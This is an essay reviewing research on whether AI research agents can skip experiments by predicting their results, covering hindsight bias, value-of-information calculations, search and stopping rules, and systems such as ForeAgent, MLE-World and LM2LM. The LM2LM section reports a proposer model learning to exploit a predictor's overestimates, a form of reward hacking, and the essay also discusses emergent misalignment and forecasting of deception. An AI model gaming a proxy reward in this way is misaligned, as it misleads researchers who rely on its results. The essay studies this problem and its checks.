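The best defence of skipping experiments is that many surprising results follow from things people already knew. Double descent had precursors in earlier work, and subliminal learning has a short derivation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates whether the spread of bad behaviour is unexpected given how the model represented the data before training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a better thinker to make better use of existing evidence.

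Deriving a known result is much easier than choosing it from all the results that seemed possible. One commenter on the forum post *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* thought that a child trained to punch doctors would of course also kick cats. The same reasoning would wrongly suggest that a model trained to prefer bad films should be harmless, and that one trained on lists of numbers should learn nothing about owls. An argument is evidence of foresight only if it rules out the results that didn't happen as well as explaining the one that did.

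Psychologists have studied hindsight bias since the 1970s. Baruch Fischhoff found that people who were told how an obscure historical event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely all along. Slovic and Fischhoff found the same bias in 1977 for the results of scientific experiments, and it shrank when people had to explain how the opposite result could have happened. This is a reason to discount claims that emergent misalignment was obvious. thezvi describes one person who had made a prediction in advance, but it was only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways.

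Hindsight can also make a result seem less predictable than it was, because once a result is famous for overturning a belief, people are tempted to describe that belief as firmer and more widespread than it was. Early accounts of double descent, for instance, overlooked people who had already observed it. Researchers also have an incentive to call their own findings surprising.

Famous surprises are a selected sample, because people remember results like emergent misalignment and forget the thousands of fine-tuning runs that went as expected. Six surprises would be a serious objection to skipping experiments if they came from 60 important findings, but a much weaker one if they came from 6,000, unless the six were worth far more than the rest. Nobody has counted how many important findings there are.

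### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some apparent surprises come from how researchers measure a result. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed tasks at which small language models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from scoring an answer as entirely right or entirely wrong. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and larger models get each token right 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the time. The chance that the whole answer is right goes from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%, but a forecaster who tracked accuracy on single tokens would see steady progress.

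The random seed can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rosie Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that near the model size where an ability appears, models trained with some seeds learn the task and others fail. The share that succeed can rise gradually with size, while a researcher who trains only one model of each size sees a sudden jump.

These explanations make many jumps less mysterious, but they don't make all of them predictable. A user who needs a complete answer still cares about the all-or-nothing score. To forecast that score, a researcher has to know in advance which smoother measure to track and how it relates to success on the task.

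### A test with forecasters who can't know the answer

A fair test would give a list of experiments to forecasters who could not have heard of the results. The list would mix famous surprises with ordinary findings and plausible results that didn't happen, as Evans's survey did, and forecasters would give a probability for each. Some experiments would be listed without the key question, and forecasters would have to say what else they would measure. Otherwise the test would not cover questions that nobody had asked.

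AI models are attractive forecasters for this because researchers could train one only on text from before, say, 2016. Telling a current model to ignore what it knows does not work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models told to do this averaged a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.11 on events before their training data ended and 0.24 on later ones. People found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.23 and 0.24. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that some models know about events up to a few months after their stated cutoff date, so that date isn't a reliable safeguard either.

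Researchers have begun to train models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models for leaks of later information by asking about 2,344 historical events from before and after their cutoffs. But no published study appears to have used such a model to predict the deep learning results above. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on less text may be weak at reasoning.

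The closest tests use ordinary models and recent findings. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) used 500 questions about scientific results. Without web access, three models scored between 0.48 and 0.57, about the same as guessing, on yes-or-no questions about papers published after their training data ended. *InquiTree* (2026) also found that research agents did worse on papers published after their cutoffs. Neither paper compares surprising results with unsurprising ones.

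In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can predict emergent misalignment now that it is well known. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each about whether training a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a certain kind of bad behaviour, such as deception. They measured the behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match how it acts in conversation. The test cases used models and datasets that the forecasters had no results for.

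Leading AI models did about as well as chance. On a test with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 51.0%. Chen and colleagues then built a system in which an AI model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with results from earlier training runs. The system was right 69.7% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.134, modestly better than the 0.172 from always predicting the average rate of 22%.

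The formula relies almost entirely on one rating of how strongly the dataset encourages bad behaviour of any kind, not just the kind in question. Chen and colleagues included it because earlier experiments had shown that narrow training can have broad effects. Before Betley's accidental discovery, a forecaster would have had little reason to use such a rating.

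## When a prediction is good enough to skip the experiment

A forecaster who is sometimes wrong can still save time, as long as the mistakes lose less time than waiting would have. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) showed how to make this comparison before running an experiment. An experiment's value is how much its result is expected to improve the researcher's decision on average, so a result that could not change the decision has no value. Losses and benefits must be measured in the same unit, and Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that hours of research can serve.

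### The value of a perfect test

Suppose a change to a training program helps with probability p, in which case it saves G hours of later work. Otherwise it wastes L hours. A researcher who adopts the change untested loses (1 − p)L on average by sometimes being wrong, and one who drops it gives up pG on average. The better of these choices still costs the smaller of the two amounts. A test that always gives the right answer would avoid that cost, so

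value of a perfect test = the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L

The researcher should skip the test if the expected benefit of its result doesn't justify the resources it uses, including computing and delay. Delay counts only for the hours when the next step can't start without the result.

Suppose G and L are both 10 hours. If p is 0.8, the researcher would adopt the change without a test and be wrong one time in five, so a perfect test would save 2 hours on average. It is worth running if it takes 1 hour but not if it takes 3. A 1-hour test is worth running when p is between 0.1 and 0.9, and a 3-hour test when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. A test that takes more than 5 hours is never worth running, because the most it can save on average is 5 hours, when p is 0.5.

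The confidence needed to skip a test therefore depends on how much time a bad change would waste. If it would waste 100 hours instead of 10, a one-hour test is worth running until the researcher is 99% sure that the change helps. If it would waste only half an hour, the test is never worth running. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained about statisticians' "superstitious awe" of .05 and .95.

Sometimes the researcher can adopt the change at once and run the test in the background. Suppose p is 0.8 and the test takes 3 hours, of which 2.5 are delay and 0.5 is computing. The researcher loses 3 hours by waiting for the result and 2 hours on average by skipping the test. If an error found by the background test takes 3 hours to undo, adopting the change while testing it loses 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 hours on average.

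Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity. No experiment on that quantity can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, so the answer's value is the most anyone should pay for one. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which lie between 0 and 1, or its rivals' lowest bid, which lies between 0 and 2. Learning its costs would raise its expected profit by 1/96, and learning the rivals' bid would raise it by 27/96. The range of possible bids is only twice as wide, but a company that knows the rivals' bid can bid just below it. A researcher choosing between experiments should likewise compare how useful the results would be rather than how uncertain they are.

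Learning both quantities would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the gains from learning each alone. So two experiments that are not worth running on their own may be worth running as a pair.

### Why average accuracy does not settle it

The two forecasters from earlier are both right 82% of the time. Forecaster A is equally accurate on every kind of idea, while forecaster B is 98% accurate on the half it is confident about and 66% accurate on the rest. Suppose a wrong prediction in either direction loses 10 hours, and a perfect test takes 1 hour.

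With forecaster A, a test is worth 1.8 hours for every idea and takes only 1 hour, so the researcher should test them all. With forecaster B, a test is worth only 0.2 hours for the half of the ideas with confident predictions, and 3.4 hours for the rest. The researcher skips the tests for the confident half, and the average time per idea falls from 1 hour to 0.6 hours, including time lost to mistakes.

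This works only if forecaster B's confidence is calibrated. If it is right 85% of the time when it states 98%, each skipped test saves 1 hour of testing but loses an average of 1.5 hours to mistakes. If it is right 98% of the time but states 85%, the researcher keeps spending an hour on each test to save an average of 0.2 hours. Overconfidence is more dangerous because a researcher who skips the tests doesn't see the mistakes, while one who runs unnecessary tests soon notices that the forecaster is nearly always right.

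The size of a forecaster's mistakes matters too. If most of them are about changes that make little difference, skipping the experiment does less harm than you would expect from the forecaster's accuracy.

### Tests that can be wrong

Real tests are noisy, so they are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time and you run it on 100 changes, each with a 70% chance of helping. On average, 70 help and 30 do harm, and the test comes out positive for 56 of the helpful changes and 6 of the harmful ones. Adopting those 62 gains 10 × (56 − 6) = 500 hours, while adopting all 100 without testing gains 400. The test is therefore worth 1 hour per change, compared with 3 hours for a perfect one.

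If 80 of the 100 changes help, the researcher gains nothing by following the same test's result, because it comes out negative for 16 helpful changes and 16 harmful ones. When the stakes are equal, a yes-or-no test is useful only if it is more reliable than the prediction it checks. This table shows when a test is worth running if the stakes are 10 hours either way.

| Test is right | Worth running at a cost of 1 hour | Worth running at a cost of 3 hours |
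|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | p from 0.1 to 0.9 | p from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 90% of the time | p from 0.2 to 0.8 | p from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 80% of the time | p from 0.3 to 0.7 | Never (breaks even at p = 0.5) |

When two versions of a model differ by one standard deviation of the run-to-run noise, one run of each picks the better version 76% of the time, and four runs of each pick it 92% of the time. If a calibrated forecaster is 80% sure which version is better, a researcher who notes only which one won learns nothing useful from a single run of each. Four runs of each are worth 1.2 hours, so someone who judged the value of testing by the first run alone would wrongly give up on testing. A very large gap between the two results could outweigh the forecast even after one run of each.

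### Choosing which experiment to run first

Researchers usually have several ideas to test. Suppose they have the three below, that each test takes one hour and gives an exact result, and that an idea that doesn't work brings no improvement. The last column is explained later.

| Idea | Chance that it works | Gain if it works | Average gain | Weitzman's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 90% | 6 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.9 |
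| Even bet | 50% | 10 hours | 5 hours | 8 |
| Long shot | 10% | 30 hours | 3 hours | 20 |

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a test would beat the best result so far, counting anything worse as zero. Before any tests, it equals the average gain, so a researcher who chooses tests this way starts with the safe bet. If that gains 6 hours, the long shot's expected improvement is 0.1 × (30 − 6), or 2.4 hours, and the even bet's is 2, so the researcher tests the long shot next. The basic version assumes that results are exact and that the researcher will use only an idea that has passed a test. It also accounts only for the next test.

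The knowledge gradient drops the first two assumptions. It measures how much one more test would raise the expected gain of the idea the researcher chooses afterward, whether or not that idea has been tested. Without tests, the researcher would choose the safe bet, with an expected gain of 5.4 hours. After testing the long shot, the researcher would use it if it worked and otherwise still choose the safe bet, so the expected gain would be 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5.4, or 7.9 hours. The long shot's knowledge gradient is therefore 2.5 hours, compared with 2.3 for the even bet and 0.5 for the safe one. The knowledge gradient is the value of information applied to the next test, and it can allow for noise. But it too covers only one test, so it would not include the benefit of running each version four times in the example above.

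An upper confidence bound is the predicted gain plus a bonus for uncertainty, usually a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 1, the scores are 7.2, 10 and 12, so the long shot again ranks first, but a multiple of 0.25 puts the even bet first. The method relies on good estimates of uncertainty, and its usual form ignores differences in the resources each experiment needs. One of the search rules in *MLE-World* replaces the standard deviation with the model's uncertainty about how a program will end.

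The economist Martin Weitzman found the best strategy for a simplified version of the problem in 1979. Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. She pays a fee to open each box and may keep the best prize she finds. Weitzman's index z for a box solves

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

where X is the prize, c is the fee and E means the average over all possible prizes. The index is the guaranteed prize that would make opening the box just barely worthwhile. For the long shot, 0.1 × (30 − z) = 1, so z is 20.

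Pandora should open the box with the highest index first, and stop once her best prize is at least as large as every remaining index. Here she tests the long shot, then the even bet, then the safe bet, and stops at the first success. After subtracting the time spent testing, this gains 7.6 hours on average, compared with 7.0 for expected improvement. Both methods end with the same idea, but Weitzman's needs fewer tests. The ideas least likely to succeed come first because a success there makes the other tests unnecessary.

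*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) explains that no other strategy does better on average in this problem. But the problem assumes that results are exact, that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, and that Pandora can't keep a prize without opening its box. The last assumption rules out adopting something untested, which is what a researcher who wants to skip experiments hopes to do. In the example, if the long shot and the even bet both fail, the researcher can adopt the safe bet untested, because the safe bet does no harm if it fails. This raises the average gain to 8.0 hours.

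### When to stop testing

In machine learning, the result for one learning rate is a good guide to the result for a similar one, so the boxes are related. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends Weitzman's rule to such cases by recalculating every index after each result. The search ends when no remaining test has an expected improvement greater than its cost, using an exchange rate set by the user, such as 1,000 seconds of computing for one percentage point of accuracy. This rule ends the whole search, whereas successive halving stops individual runs partway through.

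They proved that, on average, their method does no worse than stopping after the first test, measured by the cost of testing plus the shortfall from the best possible result. They call this guarantee the first of its kind for this type of search. It is weak, but no stronger one is possible when tests cost far more than they could gain.

The rule did fairly well in practice. Xie and colleagues compared seven stopping rules on records of training runs for 35 datasets. Theirs was among the best three on 21 to 28 of the datasets, depending on the cost of testing and the method for choosing the next test. If the rules were ranked at random, each would be in the top three on about 15. Two rules based only on how close the search is to the best result often continued until the limit of 200 tests. But simpler rules did better on two of three image datasets in another benchmark, including one that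 stops after five tests in a row without improvement.

Xie and colleagues also had to disable every stopping rule for the first 20 tests, because early forecasts were unstable. This matters little when runs take minutes, but a laboratory that can do only five large runs would have to get reliable forecasts some other way, for example from earlier projects.

### Skipping several experiments in a row

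The rule for a single test understates the risk when each step builds on the one before. If a researcher skips ten tests and each prediction has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, each prediction would need a 99.5% chance of being right.

The errors may not be independent. If all ten predictions rely on the same assumption, the chance that all are right could be as high as 95%, but if one is wrong the others probably are too. Reliability may also fall with each prediction, because the tenth concerns a model that nobody has measured since the first change. If it falls by one percentage point per step, from 95% to 86%, the chance of ten correct predictions is only 37%.

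Occasional checks limit how much work an error can spoil. Suppose each step takes a day and has a 95% chance of being right, and each check takes another day. If a check shows that anything has gone wrong since the last one, the researcher redoes those steps. A block of k steps and its check then takes (k + 1)/0.95ᵏ days on average, because the researcher repeats the block until every step is right.

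| Check after | Days for ten correct steps, predictions 95% reliable | Days for ten correct steps, predictions 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 21.1 | 20.2 |
| Every fifth step | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| Every tenth step | 18.4 | 12.2 |

At 95% reliability, checking every fifth step is much faster than checking every step, and faster than waiting until the end. At 99%, a single check at the end is slightly faster. The table assumes that the check catches every error. A real check might miss one if the researcher only asks whether the model has improved, because four helpful changes can outweigh a harmful one. It is safer to compare the total improvement with the predicted total, and to investigate any shortfall too large for noise to explain.

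Unlike random checks, which estimate how often the forecaster is wrong, checks at regular intervals limit how much work one error can spoil.

### Many predictions and a few real results

A laboratory that only needs an average can replace most of its experiments with predictions and still know how far off the answer might be. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The correction described earlier for simulated survey participants is a simple case of it.

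Suppose a laboratory wants to know the average gain from the changes that an AI agent proposes. It predicts the gains for 1,000 proposals and runs another 50, chosen at random, for which it also has predictions. The estimate is

average prediction for the 1,000 + average of (actual − predicted) for the 50

If the predictions average 2.0 and the actual gains fall short of their predictions by 0.6 on average, the estimated average gain is 1.4. Both averages contribute to its standard error. If the 1,000 predictions have a standard deviation of 4 and the 50 prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is √(4²/1,000 + 3²/50), or 0.44. This gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.3.

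If the actual gains have a standard deviation of 5, the 50 runs alone would give a standard error of 0.71. Matching the precision of the combined estimate would take about 128 runs, so the predictions save 78 runs. The interval remains valid even if the forecaster is biased, but if the predictions were unrelated to the results, the standard error would be 0.91, which is worse than the 0.71 from the runs alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving less weight to predictions that match the real results poorly.

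The 50 runs have to be a random sample. If the laboratory ran only the most promising proposals, the measured bias might not apply to the rest, unless the laboratory corrected for how it had chosen them. The method can show whether the agent's ideas are worth pursuing in general, or which of two agents has better ideas, but it gives no guarantee about any single proposal. A researcher deciding whether to adopt one change still needs a reliable prediction for that change.

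### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule counts only a result's value for the decision at hand, but the result also helps with later predictions. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 choose three experiments from each group of 16. When it had records of past experiments in the same setting, it lost 58% less gain on average from missing the best candidate. In longer projects with 24 experiments to choose, starting with such records raised the best gain found by 15.8%.

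A researcher can add this benefit to the value of the test. Suppose p is 0.8 and the stakes are again 10 hours. A perfect test is then worth 2 hours for the current decision, which doesn't justify a test that takes 3 hours. If the result would also save 0.02 hours on each of 100 later decisions, the test is worth 4 hours and the researcher should run it. This extra value is largest when the result is hard to predict and concerns something the laboratory will change repeatedly.

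Unexpected findings are harder to include, because the rule requires a list of possible results and what to do after each. The experiment that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment might have had a low value by this calculation, since its planned question had a fairly predictable answer. Suppose one run in 1,000 led to an unplanned discovery worth 2,000 hours. Each run would then be worth 2 more hours on average, and a test that takes 3 hours would be worth running for any p between 0.1 and 0.9, instead of only between 0.3 and 0.7. But nobody knows the real figures, and they must vary greatly between kinds of experiment. This added value also depends on someone examining more than the run's final score.

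When a rare error would cause a very large loss, a forecaster's track record can hardly ever justify skipping the test. If a bad change would waste 1,000 hours and a perfect test takes one hour, the researcher should skip the test only when at least 99.9% sure that the change is safe. To be 95% confident that the forecaster's error rate is below 0.1%, a laboratory would need about 3,000 random checks without an error. Those checks would take about 3,000 hours, which is more than the loss they are meant to prevent. The laboratory would need some other reason for confidence, such as a good understanding of why the change can't do serious harm.

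The calculation also assumes that losing 1,000 hours is 1,000 times as bad as losing one. Raiffa and Schlaifer state this assumption and limit it to the range of outcomes in the problem. It fails if the loss would end the project, in which case the researcher should demand even more confidence before skipping the test.

A test may also miss rare faults. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 uses. Passing such a test adds little to a confident prediction, and making the change easy to reverse may be more useful.

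## What happens when AI research agents act on predicted results

Most AI research agents write a program, run it, read the result and revise. AIDE, a widely used agent for data-science competitions, organises this loop as a tree. It drafts a few programs, repairs those that crash, and otherwise tries to improve the best one so far. AIDE runs every program in the tree once, and a run can take hours. Several newer agents predict a program's result before running it, so they can skip some runs.

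### Writing ten programs and running one

Zheng and colleagues built ForeAgent by changing only the step of AIDE that improves a working program. At that step, ForeAgent writes ten revisions instead of one. DeepSeek-V3.2 then compares them in pairs to predict which will score better, and a prediction is used only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7. ForeAgent runs only the winner and uses its measured score to decide what to try next, so it never treats a prediction as a result.

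Zheng and colleagues gave ForeAgent and AIDE 12 hours on each of five scientific tasks and repeated this three times. They report that ForeAgent converged six times as fast as AIDE. It also outscored 73.9% of human competitors on average, compared with 69.5% for AIDE.

DeepSeek-V3.2 picks the better of two programs only 61.5% of the time, but it can compare ten programs in a small fraction of the time it takes to run one. Its predictions have a correlation of about 0.35 with the actual results, so the program it ranks first out of ten should be about 0.54 standard deviations better than average. Without predictions, an agent could run several revisions and keep the one with the best validation score, which it measures on data held back from training. But Zheng and colleagues found that validation scores identify the program that does better on the final test only 72.2% of the time. By the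 bell-curve rule, an agent using this method would have to run three revisions to match one run of the program that DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks first out of ten.

The advantage depends slightly on how rare good revisions are. If a revision must be at least two standard deviations above average to be useful, 2.3% of randomly chosen revisions qualify, compared with about 6.4% of favourites. This explains a roughly threefold speed-up, but not a sixfold one. The rest may come from measuring the time each agent takes to reach a certain score. Progress slows as scores rise, so a small lead in score can save many hours.

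The sixfold figure also comes from only 15 runs. Four fifths of the improvement in the average score came from one task, spotting cacti in aerial photographs, and on two others both agents were at or near the maximum. When ForeAgent ran its top two revisions instead of one, its average fell to 64.2%, below AIDE's. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy validation scores, but if such a small change can lower the average by ten points, a gain of four points could easily be luck.

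Foster and colleagues found a smaller speed-up in a much larger test, with ten 24-hour attempts at each of 20 machine learning tasks. Their agent writes 15 candidate programs, a language model compares them in a knockout tournament using the scores of earlier programs, and the agent runs only the winner. It reached the ordinary agent's 24-hour score in 14.9 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast. The same model wrote and judged the candidates, so the gain did not come from using a more capable model as the judge.

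The average score, on a scale where 1 is the best published result, rose from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the judge run five-minute trials first raised it to 0.729, although the trials slowed the agent down at the beginning. Foster and colleagues also tested an impractical method that ran all 15 candidates at every step, kept the one with the best validation score, and counted only the time that candidate took. This method scored 0.748. Even far better predictions would therefore have added little unless the agent also wrote better candidates to choose from.

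### Using a predicted result in place of a run

*MLE-World* goes further, because its agent sometimes continues from a predicted result without checking it. It uses a small language model (4 billion parameters) trained on 497,056 programs that agents had already run. Given a new program, the model predicts everything the program would print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score.

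At each step the agent writes four programs, and the model predicts their output. One of five search rules then uses these predictions to choose a program or write a new one. The simplest rule chooses the program with the best predicted score, and another repeatedly revises a program in response to its predicted errors. The agent then decides whether to run the resulting program.

The model first predicts which type of error will occur, if any, and the probability it gives that prediction is its confidence. The agent runs the program if confidence is below a threshold, which is 50% for a predicted success and 56% or 83% for a predicted crash, depending on the search rule. The threshold is higher for crashes because they usually happen within seconds, so checking takes little time. Otherwise, the agent repairs or improves the program as if the predicted output were real. Regardless of confidence,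 it always runs a program with a new best predicted score, since it can submit only programs it has tested, and never runs one it expects to exceed the time limit.

In tests on 17 competitions with a 12-hour limit, an ordinary agent spent 9.9 hours running programs and placed at the 45th percentile of human competitors on average. Agents that used predictions but skipped no runs placed between the 47th and 52nd percentiles, depending on which of five search rules they followed. Skipping runs whose results were predicted confidently then cut running time by 30–40%, to between 4.8 and 6.2 hours, and final results stayed about the same or improved slightly. Chance could explain most of the differences between search rules, but not the time savings. In a separate test, skipping runs by confidence used 19% less running time than skipping at random, with similar final results.

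The model's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of the test programs, compared with 41.1% for a much larger model without this training. The test programs were not in the training data, but they came from tasks that were. On three tasks left out of training, accuracy was 53.3%. The search tests also used only familiar tasks, so they show what a laboratory might save on a problem it has worked on extensively, not on a new one.

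Many of the savings may come from avoiding broken programs, since 52% of the programs in the training data crashed and 7% ran out of time. Predicting that a program will crash is useful, but it is different from predicting whether a sound idea will work. The model's confidence applies to its prediction of the type of error, not to its predicted score. Its predicted scores were within 5% of the real ones 78% of the time, but copying the score of the most similar past program came that close 56% of the time.

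### Choosing three experiments out of sixteen

Wang and colleagues tested choices among working experiments. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gains from 16 changes to a model's training or operation, and the researchers treated only its top three as having been run. They measured the loss as the difference between the best gain among all 16 changes and the best gain among those three. The table gives this loss as a share of the loss from choosing three at random. The "look-up" method predicts gains from the most similar past changes, without reasoning.

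| Setting | Look-up | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training OLMo3-100M | 14% | 21% | 5% |
| Training a diffusion language model | 16% | 29% | 4% |
| Improving a model's mathematics | 47% | 55% | 33% |
| Improving a model's programming | 51% | 53% | 20% |
| Speeding up text generation | 38% | 84% | 59% |

Opus 5 did better than random choice in every case, even without past records. Predicting all 16 results cost about $6, while a typical experiment cost about $127, so skipping 13 experiments would save roughly $1,650. For OLMo3-100M, Opus 5's choices fell short of the best result by 0.0028 bits per byte without records and 0.0007 with them. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, about 0.0054, so some of the changes it missed may have scored best by chance.

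In the longer projects mentioned earlier, 16 new changes became available in each of eight rounds, and Opus 5 chose three per round and saw their results before choosing again. Its gain was 15.8% higher when it started with 244 records from the same setting than when it started without them. This difference measures the value of the records, not of prediction itself, and the budget of 24 runs excludes the 244 runs that produced the records. Records from four other settings raised the best gain by 11.6%, which is more encouraging for a laboratory starting a new project because it could reuse results it already has.

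Wang and colleagues drew every change from a fixed set of 231 that they had already tested, so Opus 5's choices could not affect which changes became available later. Prediction errors have more serious effects when an agent learns to propose changes that a predictor rates highly.

### Training an agent on predicted gains

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* calls its method LM2LM. As described earlier, it trains one model, the proposer, on gains that another model predicts, because a training run for every suggestion would be far too expensive. The loop works like this:

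1. The proposer reads about a model and up to eight earlier results, some of them predicted, and suggests eight changes.
2. GPT-6 Sol, with records of real experiments in its prompt, predicts the gain from each change.
3. Training makes the proposer more likely to suggest changes that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely to suggest the rest.
4. After steps 16, 40 and 64 of the 96 training steps, the team runs between 31 and 38 of the changes with the highest predictions and adds the results to GPT-6 Sol's records.

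The main version scored about 25,000 suggestions with only 200 real runs, including the 100 that supplied the initial records. Producing these data cost about $40,000. Running every suggestion would have cost almost $5 million at the average cost of the real runs. LM2LM also shortens the wait. The runs within each batch don't depend on one another, so with enough machines, the 200 runs would take four rounds of waiting.

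The team then tested the trained proposer's suggestions on models or training lengths that were not in its training. For ordinary language models, the average improvement was 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6 Sol's suggestions. Before training, the proposer's suggestions had made models worse by 0.008 on average. But about four fifths of the improvement came from one family of models, Qwen3. Without that family, the average improvement was 0.0044, and no other method averaged more than 0.0031. After training, 39% of the proposer's suggestions still made models worse.

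The loop went wrong when the team added no new records. Training raises the predicted gain, which is the real gain plus GPT-6 Sol's error. The proposer can therefore get a higher reward by finding better changes or by finding changes whose gains GPT-6 Sol overestimates, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

This happened with the NanoChat change described earlier, which alters how much text the model processes between updates. GPT-6 Sol gave the change rewards between 0.7 and 1.25, while real runs would have given about −1.46. Each time the proposer suggested the change, training made the proposer more likely to suggest it again, until it dominated the NanoChat suggestions.

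By the end, GPT-6 Sol ordered only 37% of pairs of suggestions correctly, which is worse than guessing. This probably happened because the proposer had stopped suggesting most of the changes that GPT-6 Sol rated poorly. Among the remaining suggestions, those with the highest predictions were often the ones GPT-6 Sol overrated most.

Running the top-rated suggestions interrupted this process. The first batch included the NanoChat change, and GPT-6 Sol gave it a reward of −1.66 after seeing the results. The change's share of suggestions peaked at 45% and then fell to 8%. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was still 61% at the end, similar to DeepSeek-V3.2's in ForeAgent. When the team ran suggestions chosen at random, the first batch did not include the change. The second batch exposed the problem, but the proposer took time to respond, and the change's share peaked at 80% shortly afterwards.

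Training amplifies correct predictions in the same way. GPT-6 Sol favoured a particular optimizer for OLMo models, and the optimizer's share of OLMo suggestions rose from 7% to 78%. In real runs, 93% of the suggestions using it were improvements. A fixed set of records can therefore still produce a good proposer. A proposer trained with 200 fixed records, the same number of real runs as LM2LM, achieved an average improvement of 0.0148, compared with 0.0171 for LM2LM. It is hard to say how much of that difference is due to chance without repeated training runs of each version.

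### Searching harder for the predictor's favourite

Choosing whatever a predictor rates highest also selects for its errors, an effect called over-optimization that grows with the number of options. Suppose the real gains from a set of changes and the prediction errors each have a standard deviation of 1. One change in 100 is a trap, which the predictor rates at +6 but which makes the model worse by 2. The table shows what happens when a researcher adopts the change with the highest prediction.

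| Changes considered | Chance that the favourite is a trap | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | −2.0 |

Without the traps, considering more changes would always help. The change with the highest predicted gain would still be worse than predicted, but its average real gain would rise from 1.1 with ten changes to 2.3 with 1,000. Rare, large prediction errors do little harm in a short list, but a long search will almost certainly find one. Reinforcement learning resembles a very long search because it tries thousands of suggestions and repeats the ones with high predictions.

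If an agent runs the candidate with the best predicted score before building on it, a candidate wrongly predicted to do well wastes only one run. ForeAgent always does this, and the agent in *MLE-World* does so whenever a program has a new best predicted score. In LM2LM, the proposer can learn from thousands of predictions before the next real run, so a prediction error can affect many proposals before a real result can reveal it.

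Random checks are not enough to prevent this. The predictor in the example is badly wrong about only 1% of changes, well within the 5% error rate that the 59 random checks in an earlier section allow. Running the favourites is a better way to find the errors that a search is about to exploit. But favourites are a biased sample, so a laboratory still needs random checks to estimate the predictor's overall error rate.

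### What changes with larger experiments

These systems worked on competition tasks or fairly small models. The largest model in LM2LM's final tests had 486 million parameters, and its real runs took 1.7 hours on average. Screening is more attractive for larger experiments, since a prediction costs about the same whether the run it replaces costs $100 or $100,000. But keeping the predictor accurate also becomes more expensive, because it requires real runs. LM2LM used 100 of them for this during training, which would cost $10 million at the $100,000 price of Allen-Zhu's largest runs.

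A laboratory could test the changes predicted to work best on small models instead, but some changes that help small models do not help large ones. This would reward the proposer for finding changes that work only at the small size. LM2LM's tests on new model sizes are mildly encouraging but cover a narrow range.

It is also unclear what happens when a laboratory adopts one change after another. Wang et al. and LM2LM both measured every change against the same starting recipe. In real research, each improvement changes the recipe that the next experiment starts from, so old records gradually become less relevant. Two changes that each help alone may also interfere when combined. Neither paper tested a long project in which changes build on each other, and leading AI companies, which have far larger collections of past runs, have not published comparable results.
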